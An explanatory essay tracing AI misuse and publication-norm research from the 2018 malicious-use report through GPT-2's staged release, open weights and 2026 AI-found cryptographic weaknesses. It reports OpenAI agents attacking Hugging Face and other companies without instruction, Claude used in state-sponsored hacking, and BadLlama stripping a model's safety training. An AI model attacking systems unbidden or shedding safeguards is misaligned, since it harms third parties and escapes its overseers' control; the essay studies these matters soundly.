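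A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) presented the results along with further research. Seven of the 26 authors worked at FHI, four at CSER and three at OpenAI. Others came from the security company Endgame, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Another author, Helen Toner, worked at Open Philanthropy, which was by then funding FHI. According to GovAI, staff from GovAI and FHI did most of the preparation, and more than 50 news outlets covered the report.

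The report covered only deliberate harm, and only from technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It left out accidents, unemployment and races between developers. Its authors acknowledged that they still disagreed about a good deal.

### How AI changes an attack

The argument starts from a few properties of AI systems. A trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and copying it costs little. New algorithms spread within days or weeks. A system can also outperform any human, and can keep an attacker anonymous and far from the victim. Brundage and colleagues derived three changes from these properties.

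First, AI would *expand existing threats*. An ordinary phishing email goes to thousands of people and fools very few. "Spear phishing", in which the attacker researches one person and tailors a message to them, works much better but takes skilled labour. If software can do the research and writing, more people can carry out such attacks, perhaps without speaking the victim's language, and they can target people who were not worth the trouble before.

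AI would also *introduce new threats*. Some would involve tasks that people cannot do, such as imitating a stranger's voice perfectly or steering every drone in a large swarm. Others would exploit weaknesses in AI systems. Changing a few pixels in the image of a stop sign can make a self-driving car misread it, and cars running the same software might all fail at once.

Finally, AI would *change the typical character of threats*, making attacks more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. This would largely result from the first two changes, since tailored attacks become common once they are cheap.

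The report applies the argument to digital, physical and political security, with short fictional scenes for each:

- **Digital.** An AI system works out from a woman's online profile that she likes model trains. She opens an infected brochure for train sets, and the attackers get her password for the security robot she manages.
- **Physical.** Someone hides a bomb in a cleaning robot of the same make as a ministry's own. It sweeps floors with the others until it recognises the finance minister.
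- **Political.** A man writes angry posts about corruption and buys smoke bombs for a protest. The police detain him because a prediction system has flagged him as a threat.

Brundage and colleagues made four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should consider misuse when they choose what to work on, and should warn the people affected when they foresee harm. The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of handling misuse, especially computer security. More groups should join the discussion, including businesses, ethicists and the general public. Brundage and colleagues also asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold their findings.

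The recommendations were modest because the authors mainly wanted to draw attention to the subject. Their most concrete suggestion was more *red teaming*, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Leading developers now do this routinely. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that in 2025 several added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The 2018 report deserves some credit for promoting the practice in AI, though security experts had used it for years.

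### The forecasts and the record

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* identified no publicly documented attack that had used AI. But in a survey at Black Hat, a large security conference, 62 per cent of respondents thought attackers would use AI within 12 months.

Faked voices and faces appeared early, but faked live video took longer. The first "deepfakes", videos that swap one person's face for another's, spread online while the report was still being written. In March 2019 thieves took €220,000 from a British energy company by imitating the voice of its German parent company's chief executive, according to the firm's insurer. The report had suggested that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pose as another person in a video chat. In early 2024, about a year after the five-year period ended, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after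 a video call with fake colleagues. By May 2025 the FBI was warning of impostors who used AI-generated voice messages to pose as senior American officials.

The prediction about language and skill also came true. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used its Claude models to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, although they could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without help.

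Automated hacking came later than many people had expected, and then improved quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though Claude sometimes invented passwords.

The broadest review of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and others, to which more than 100 experts contributed. Published that February, it concluded that fully "autonomous attacks remain limited". TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* explains that AI agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and could not recover from simple errors. The assessment was out of date by that summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked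 Hugging Face and other companies. Nobody had told the agents to attack, so the incident falls outside the 2018 report's definition of malicious use. But the victims needed the same defences as they would have against a deliberate attack, so the distinction between misuse and accident looks less useful than it did in 2018.

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make attackers harder to identify. In the cases Anthropic described, AI partly made them easier to identify, because they were using a company's service and the company could examine their activity. But those cases include only attackers who were caught, and no company can examine the activity of someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer.

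The evidence on political security is mixed. The 2026 report, which came out before the American midterm elections in November, found that AI-written text could change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but that real manipulation with AI, though documented, was not yet widespread. On surveillance, OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users wanted help designing tools to monitor social media. This shows that officials were interested, but not that they built the tools.

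The forecasts about physical attacks have fared worst. Armies now use drones in enormous numbers, but the report's main concern was small groups and individuals, and no well-known real event yet resembles the scene with the cleaning robot. The 2026 report's account of malicious use covers scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but not robots, partly because the report deals only with general-purpose AI.

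The 2018 report also missed two harms that now get much attention. None of its scenarios involves someone using AI to make a biological weapon. It is still unclear whether it should have included one. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that models can help troubleshoot laboratory work, but that practical barriers make the real increase in risk very uncertain.

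The other omission is harder to excuse, because Brundage and colleagues knew that people were using deepfakes to make pornography but discussed this mainly as an early sign that the public might stop trusting video evidence. Much of the harm since then has been to the people in the pictures, most of them women and girls. AAP cites a study in which 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialised in simulating the undressing of women.

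### When more investment helps the defender

The 2018 report did not settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI in the long run. Garfinkel and Dafoe, who had both worked on the report, studied a narrower version of the question. Their 2019 paper, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, gave the mathematics behind their finding that extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

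Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find each flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. The defender fixes the flaws it finds, so the attacker can use only those that it finds and the defender misses. The expected number of usable flaws is 100*p*(1 − *p*), which is 9 when *p* is 0.1, 25 when *p* is 0.5, and 9 again when *p* is 0.9.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's own model works in the same way but starts from effort, and it lets the two sides spend different amounts. Let N be the number of flaws, A the attacker's effort and D the defender's, with one unit of effort finding one flaw on average. The expected number of usable flaws is

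min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. When both sides spend the same amount, *p* is just effort divided by the number of flaws. With 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Effort by each side | Flaws only the attacker finds | Effort an attacker needs to expect one such flaw |
|---|---|---|
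| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |

The two authors call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. But an attacker may need only a few flaws. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear site, used four previously unknown flaws in Windows. In the model, an attacker still has more than eight when both sides have found 90 per cent of the flaws. Both would have to find about 99 per cent before the attacker could expect fewer than one. More investment may therefore favour defenders for a long time before it makes them safe.

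The model rests on three stated assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws, and each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed these in an appendix and found that the basic pattern still held. The defender benefits if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which may happen when they use similar automated tools. New flaws matter more in practice. Defenders win in the long run only if they can find most flaws faster than programmers create them.

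The model also assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. One of the 2018 report's fictional scenes shows why this matters. New tools for finding flaws make large companies' systems safer, but criminals use the same tools against older phones and laptops that lack the latest fixes, and infect hundreds of millions of devices.

According to the 2026 safety report, an AI agent in one competition found 77 per cent of the flaws in real software. If attackers and defenders both did that well, attackers would be left with about 18 flaws in every 100 under the model, and further progress would favour defenders. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because competition organisers can calculate such a percentage only for flaws they already know about.

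Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps in its line, and the attacker can concentrate its forces on one of them. With enough troops on both sides, the defender can cover the whole front, and the attacker usually needs a large local advantage to break through.

Missile attacks probably don't follow the pattern. If each interceptor stops its target 80 per cent of the time, and every missile that gets past hits a ship, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors produce 2 hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 20. The defender never manages to cover everything, because so many interceptors would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that defenders against drone swarms might eventually fill the air around a target, but they were far from certain. They presented the subject to military readers that December in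 *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019).

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Some technologies might never reach a stage that favours defence. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which circulated in 2018 and came out in a journal the next year, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

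Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people in every million might use one, and that would be enough to destroy many cities. In reality, nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce, which Bostrom put down to luck.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have widely varying motives. Bostrom defined devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He argued that nobody should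 be confident the hypothesis was false, but did not claim it was true.

Bostrom thought that if destruction became as easy as in his example, only extremely effective policing could prevent it. He imagined a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculated that, at $140 per person a year, watching the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of its output.

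The main objection is that such a system would be an ideal tool for a tyrant. Bostrom raised this objection himself, quoting the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that a surveillance system would be hard to dismantle if the wrong people gained control of it, even after years of lawful use. Bostrom conceded that building one and leaving it mostly switched off would still risk "turnkey totalitarianism".

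He gave three replies. First, designers could require several independent bodies to approve any use of the system, and could hide from investigators whatever they did not need to see. Second, a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic after a disaster. Third, even if the risk of tyranny rose overall, accepting it might be worthwhile to avoid devastation. He added that waiting for clear evidence of a black ball could be fatal, because the warning might come only days or hours ahead and the system would take years to build.

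Bostrom's point about timing is his strongest, but it supports any kind of preparation. That includes the narrower measures he also suggested, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling the machines that make it. The third reply is much weaker. FHI counted a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so Bostrom was weighing one such catastrophe against another, or against a devastation that people might recover from, and he gave no probability for either. He said that the paper offered no overall verdict on surveillance. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on stronger governance, according to an abstract of *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018).

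Bostrom's tags would do much the same thing as the system in the malicious use report that flags the protester. Brundage and colleagues had listed state surveillance among the threats, and thought that stopping authoritarian governments from making full use of AI would be even harder than protecting debate in democracies. Bostrom's safeguards depend on rulers accepting limits on their own power, and rulers who accept such limits are the least likely to misuse the system.

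## Whether AI research should be published

In the malicious use report, Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should sometimes withhold their findings. At the time, the leading companies published most of their work. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their newest research at conferences, and OpenAI had "open" in its name. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) wrote that he knew of no academic work that directly asked whether this openness was good for the world in the long run. His FHI report was a first attempt at an answer, and the journal *Global Policy* published a version in 2017.

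### What a developer can be open about

Bostrom treated openness as several separate choices, each a matter of degree. Even the most open laboratory could go further, for example by putting webcams and microphones in its meeting rooms so that outsiders could follow along. He expected different results from different kinds of openness:

| What a developer shares | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the short run, but could make the end of a race dangerously close |
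| Data | Much the same, with the added problem of users' privacy |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if they reveal little else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, because society can prepare but rivals may race harder |
| Goals and governance | Generally good, because it can build trust between rivals |

Bostrom's case for short-term benefits was a standard economic argument that one person's use of an algorithm doesn't limit anyone else's, so giving it away spreads the benefits at almost no cost. He expected only a small gain, because so much AI research was already public.

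In the long run, a company that cannot profit from its ideas may invest less in finding them. But it would still have some reasons to do research, because its staff need practice to understand other people's discoveries, rivals take time to copy an idea, and talented young researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom could not tell whether a general rule requiring openness would speed up AI or slow it down. He thought one laboratory's voluntary openness would probably speed it up, and that faster progress would do more good than harm for some time, despite the dangers of AI weapons and surveillance.

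### The leader's margin for safety

The long-term danger of openness is that it shrinks the front-runner's lead. If every team has the same algorithms, only data and computing power separate them. In FHI's race model, a front-runner with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions, unless sharing also makes the teams friendly enough to offset the smaller lead.

Bostrom gave the example of a safety method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is finished. A developer a year ahead of its rivals could do this work and still finish first, but one three months ahead could not. In a close race, any precaution that makes a system less capable also puts its developer at a disadvantage. The more teams there are near the front, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards.

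Elon Musk had defended OpenAI's openness by arguing that if everyone has AI, no small group can dominate the rest. Bostrom agreed that openness would make such a monopoly less likely, but he also described how it could help a small group win. In his simple model, a lone researcher has just under a 10 per cent chance of coming up with any particular idea in the time available, while ten researchers working together have a 63 per cent chance. If the final system needs five ideas and everyone works in secret, the group is about 13,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all five. If four of the ideas are public, the group is less than seven times as likely to find the last one. Openness therefore helps small teams much more when they lack an idea than when they lack computing power.

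Bostrom's overall verdict depends on how much weight one gives to future generations. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive, and who expects superintelligence to prolong life, has a strong reason to want it soon, because almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year. That person may also welcome a close race, because it makes the gains more likely to be widely shared. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live should care much more about existential risk, and so about keeping the option to pause.

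The two views are closer than this suggests, because extinction would also kill the people now alive. Even if 1 per cent of them died because of a year's delay, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point. The weight given to future people changes how much delay is worthwhile, but a large enough risk justifies some delay on either view.

Bostrom suggested that early openness has little downside, since rivals would learn most of the information anyway before the race ended. A project could start open and close later. But he recognized that a promise to share is not credible if the developer can reverse it. Three years later, OpenAI withheld a model for safety reasons.

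### When knowledge helps attackers more than defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing a piece of research increases or reduces deliberate misuse. They left out accidents, military instability and the ordinary benefits of science, which a researcher deciding whether to publish would also need to consider.

Publication helps attackers who can use the knowledge but would not otherwise have had it. Suppose 100 groups want to misuse a new method. If 10 could invent it themselves and 60 could not use it even after reading the paper, publication helps the remaining 30. Shevlane and Dafoe called this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Which groups fall within it depends on what the researchers release. A new idea helps skilled groups that would not have thought of it. Working code helps less skilled ones, and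 a trained model helps groups that cannot afford to train their own.

Shevlane and Dafoe rejected a common excuse for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They told researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a sensible way to set a norm, but a laboratory can't use it to predict what its own restraint will achieve while others ignore the norm.

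Defenders, too, benefit only if they did not already have the knowledge and can use it. The benefit then also depends on how many people will work on a defence, whether a good defence is possible, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. A warning is most valuable when the danger was not already obvious.

Nearly all of these factors favor disclosing software flaws. Attackers can often find a flaw themselves, so secrecy gives little protection. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. Security researchers therefore tend to warn the software's maker first and tell the public later.

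In other fields, publication helps defenders less. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Publishing methods of enriching uranium in the 1960s would have been worse, since it would have helped India and Pakistan build weapons that could destroy each other's cities without helping either country build better bunkers.

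Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often more like these cases than like software, because many of its misuses exploit social habits. The thieves who imitated a German chief executive in 2019 relied on people recognising one another by voice. That habit is useful, and a software update can't remove it. Software that detects fake voices might help, but running it on every telephone call would require surveillance and a lot of computing power, and would flag some genuine calls. An attacker can also use a detector to find out which fakes get past it.

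"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Its examples support the claim that AI needs its own rules, but they do not show how large the fraction is, because nobody had measured the factors that determine whether publication helps or harms security for a representative set of AI papers.

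### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was the best test available at the time. OpenAI had trained this language model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could write several fairly coherent paragraphs in many styles. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI announced that it would not release the full model because of worries about malicious use, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It also held back the training code and the full dataset. Brundage, who had led the malicious use report at FHI, co-wrote the announcement.

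OpenAI first released a much smaller version of GPT-2, which MIT Technology Review put at 8 per cent of the full size. In May it announced a staged release and published a version about a quarter of the full size. A version half the full size followed in August. In November, nine months after the first version, OpenAI released the full model, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

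In the meantime, OpenAI let four outside research groups study the full model. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. According to OpenAI, the quarter-size version scored 6.07, the half-size version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Terrorism specialists at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies.

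Machine-written text proved difficult to detect. OpenAI's detector identified about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. If a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds will catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also wrongly flag 49,500 written by people.

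By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This only weakly supports its caution, since the result would be the same if the model were too poor to be worth misusing.

OpenAI also could not keep the method to itself. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy to show that withholding the model was futile. But Hugging Face and a team in Seattle kept their largest models private for a time. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would release a copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and others. OpenAI had no power over any of them, so the norm had some influence even though anyone with enough skill and money could ignore it.

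According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers thought the announcement was a bid for publicity and complained that they could not check the results, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, also found academic language researchers largely hostile. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) took no position on the decision but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company for considering how people might misuse a model before releasing it.

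Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one in full, he wrote that they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them. Shevlane and Dafoe traced the second argument to computer security, where it works because programmers can fix the flaws researchers find.

GPT-2 was too weak to settle the argument over publication, but its release was low-stakes practice for releasing stronger models. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI staff described what they had learned and judged both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating.

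### Structured access and open weights

OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers, and from June 2020 approved customers could send it text and receive replies. Shevlane generalized this approach in *Structured Access* (2022), which proposed that developers let people use a system while controlling what they do with it and preventing them from copying or altering it.

Structured access partly solves the problem he and Dafoe described. If everyone uses one copy on one company's servers, the company can block a harmful use for everyone, much as a website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor. It can also close the accounts of people who misuse the system, as Anthropic and OpenAI have since done. Structured access also lets a leading company sell its product without giving its methods to rivals, which preserves the lead Bostrom wanted it to have.

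This arrangement makes users depend on the company, which can change the model without warning, raise the price, or refuse access to a researcher whose findings would embarrass it. Access controls are also useless once someone steals the weights.

Meta instead shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked them within about a week. That July it let almost anyone download the next version. Releasing weights gives users much more than publishing a paper does, because they don't need the skill to reproduce the research or the money to train a model. The developer cannot take the weights back, and users may be able to remove its safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's new models for less than $200.

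GovAI, by then independent of Oxford, argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) that some models might soon be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues replied to this kind of worry in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wanted critics to measure *marginal* risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with a search engine or a closed model, and found that most studies of misuse had not measured it. This test is very close to Shevlane and Dafoe's question about what attackers would have known anyway, but it puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a model.

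In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its staff retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it added little to what other open models already offered. This was a much better test than anything OpenAI had done in 2019. The release also shows how the argument from marginal risk can lead to steadily more dangerous releases, since each new model can be justified as only slightly more dangerous than the last. Shevlane and Dafoe advised choosing a rule for the whole field to prevent this.

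### What secrecy costs

People who believe AI is dangerous can still favor openness, because those who build a system are poor judges of its safety. Bostrom noted that it is easier to deceive oneself about safety than about capability, because developers quickly learn when a system doesn't work but may not quickly learn of a hidden danger. Outsiders can correct that bias only if they can examine the system. They may also care more about safety than the staff do, since they have less to gain from the product.

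Secrecy also makes it hard to hold a company to account. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is withholding a model to protect the public or to protect its profits. The same firm usually decides what is dangerous, who may check that judgment, and who gets the advantage of using the technology first. A few such firms could end up with enormous power over everyone else, another danger that Bostrom and Dafoe took seriously.

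Open weights have benefits that no form of controlled access can provide. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to another company, a poorer country can adapt it to a language with few paying customers, and a scientist can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. A dispute with an American firm cannot end their access.

Some of these benefits do not require publishing everything. Independent testers can examine a model on the company's servers, provided the company cannot choose friendly testers or suppress their results. Developers can publish safety methods and test results without the weights. But to be protected from the developer's own power, users need a copy that the developer cannot switch off, and the developer could not switch off a criminal's copy either. Better access rules cannot remove this conflict. The case for open weights is therefore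 strong for models whose worst uses society can withstand, and much weaker for a model that would give many people the means to kill on a large scale.

### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

Cryptography is a hard case for both sides, because its experts have long relied on open attacks to decide which systems to trust. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The security company Qtonic Quantum reports that Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and that the proposal was withdrawn 17 hours after publication. HAWK had been open to public scrutiny since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, but that scrutiny exposed the weakness only after an AI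 system was used.

On 30 November Anthropic published a larger set of results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Leading systems meant to withstand quantum computers are based on lattices. Some of these systems use "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes them efficient but may also help an attacker. Anthropic's most prominent result was a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices.

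The number of steps the attack needs grows surprisingly slowly as *n*, one measure of the lattice's size, increases. If breaking a system took 2^*n* steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2^256 to 2^512. If it took *n*^(log *n*) steps, with logarithms to base 2, the same change would raise the number only from 2^64 to 2^81. The new attack belongs to this slower-growing family, but it needs vastly more steps than this simple example.

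The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) judged the practical danger of the attack in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Some of its members had received the results two weeks before publication. Against the smallest versions of the two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The best earlier methods need far fewer, but they are still far beyond practical reach. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so they do not grow in the way that favours the new attack. The group still expected the attack to improve soon.

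In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, publication gives attackers almost nothing they can use now, and it gives defenders a reason to study structured lattices while there is time. Alternatives exist, including unstructured lattices, for which Anthropic found no better attack, and hybrids that combine two kinds of mathematics. CIRG recommended the highest security level that each application can support, and designs that let engineers replace one method quickly. Replacing cryptography everywhere takes years, but here that is a reason to warn people early. The case for publication would be weaker if someone found a version of the attack that needed much less computation, because spies could then read messages they had recorded in the meantime, which no later upgrade would protect.

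Two days later American agencies disclosed that AI companies had told them of other discoveries, which affect some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the American government and were not publishing their methods. The newer post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses.

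Under the framework, it would be better here to publish a warning without the method. A defence exists, but adopting it takes much longer than installing a software patch. The two companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, while a presidential order from June gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the laboratories have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, among potential attackers, publication would most help governments that have the computers but don't know the method.

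Secrecy may not keep the idea from rivals for long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could too. Even a warning reveals to rivals that there is something to find.

Withholding the details also makes the defenders' job harder. The NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several unapproved methods, some of them common on ordinary websites, but did not say whether any of them was broken. Engineers elsewhere cannot tell which replacements are most urgent, and outside cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are. The NSA can check, but it also breaks other countries' codes, so it has a reason to want some weaknesses to stay secret. A sensible compromise would be to give the details to a few independent cryptographers now and set a date for publishing them. CIRG had already asked AI laboratories to share which systems they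 had tried to break, including those they failed to break.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser stressed that withholding a result is different from not looking for one. She supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, because nobody can confine mathematics to a few laboratories or countries (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that.

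VandeHei reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this line of work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He did not know whether all the companies had agreed. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Reuters as confirming that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed the reports of its request on 8 December.

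A pause would leave less for a thief to steal, which matters if the companies' security is poor. But the weaknesses exist in the mathematics whether or not American companies look for them. A pause therefore makes sense only if it is short, or if rivals are unlikely to find the same weaknesses before everyone has moved to the new standards.

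## The 2019 survey of American attitudes to AI

Executives and security officials make most decisions about what AI developers may publish, sell or export. Voters could change those decisions, but by 2018 most surveys had asked them only about single uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons or face recognition. Baobao Zhang, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, worked with Dafoe on a much broader survey. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports the answers of 2,000 American adults on subjects from job losses to an arms race with China. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's partner, was one of the two funders.

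### How the survey worked

The polling company YouGov ran the survey online between 6 and 14 June 2018. It interviewed 2,387 people and selected 2,000 of them to match census data on the adult population's sex, age, race and education. It then weighted the answers so that under-represented groups counted for more, and adjusted the weights to fit the 2016 presidential vote. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to search the data for chance results.

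Before asking for opinions on AI, the survey described it as computer systems that do things usually requiring human intelligence, and that can do them without explicit instructions. Each respondent also saw five examples, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translating languages, blocking spam and diagnosing skin cancer.

After this introduction, 41 per cent of respondents supported developing AI, 22 per cent opposed it, 28 per cent were neutral, and 10 per cent did not know. The examples may have raised support, because nearly all of them were useful or harmless and none was a weapon.

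Support for developing AI was higher among men (47 per cent) than women (35 per cent), and higher among college graduates (57 per cent) than people with no more than a high-school education (29 per cent). It was 59 per cent in households earning over $100,000 and 33 per cent in those earning under $30,000. These characteristics overlap, but each was still associated with support after Zhang and Dafoe controlled for the others. They suggested that people whose jobs are easier to automate like AI less, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

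Respondents agreed much more widely that AI, robots or both need careful management, with 82 per cent agreeing and 6 per cent disagreeing. Each person saw one of the three versions at random, and the wording made no clear difference. In a 2017 European Union survey, 88 per cent had agreed with the same statement about both AI and robots. The statement is easy to agree with because it mentions no cost and does not say who should do the managing.

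### Whom people trusted

Zhang and Dafoe asked people how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI in the public's interest and, separately, to manage its development and use in the public's interest. The table shows the share who had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence.

| Organisation | To develop AI | To manage AI |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | not asked |
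| US military | 49% | not asked |
| Technology companies | 44% | 42% |
| A non-profit such as OpenAI | 40% | not asked |
| Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group | not asked | 39% |
| Google | 39% | 33% |
| US civilian or federal government | 30% | 27% |
| United Nations | not asked | 29% |
| Facebook | 19% | 21% |

Each person rated only five organisations on each question, so the margins of error are around four percentage points. The universities' lead over the military is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the federal government's lower rating is not. Most Americans wanted someone to manage AI carefully, but no organisation on the list had the confidence of a majority to do so, and Americans had less confidence in the federal government than in the companies it might regulate.

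Facebook scored low partly because its chief executive had testified to Congress about a data scandal two months before the survey. But Facebook had also done badly in a pilot survey in 2017.

In studies of genetically modified food, people who distrust the industry or its regulators tend to oppose the technology. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) tested for the same pattern in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and found that people's trust in the organisations that develop or manage AI did not predict their support for developing it.

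### Thirteen problems

Each person also considered five of 13 problems that AI might cause. They estimated the chance that each problem would affect large numbers of Americans within ten years, and rated, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very), how important it was for companies and governments to manage it. Zhang and Dafoe ranked the problems by multiplying the average chance by the average importance.

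| Problem | Chance | Importance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 69% | 2.56 | 1.77 |
| Data privacy | 67% | 2.62 | 1.75 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 69% | 2.53 | 1.74 |
| Cyberattacks | 66% | 2.59 | 1.71 |
| Safety of self-driving vehicles | 62% | 2.56 | 1.58 |
| Job losses from automation | 62% | 2.50 | 1.56 |
| AI that acts against human values | 60% | 2.55 | 1.54 |
| Errors in diagnosing disease | 60% | 2.52 | 1.52 |
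| US–China arms race | 60% | 2.52 | 1.52 |
| Bias in hiring | 60% | 2.54 | 1.52 |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 2.58 | 1.42 |
| Bias in criminal justice | 56% | 2.53 | 1.41 |
| Failure of critical AI systems | 55% | 2.47 | 1.36 |

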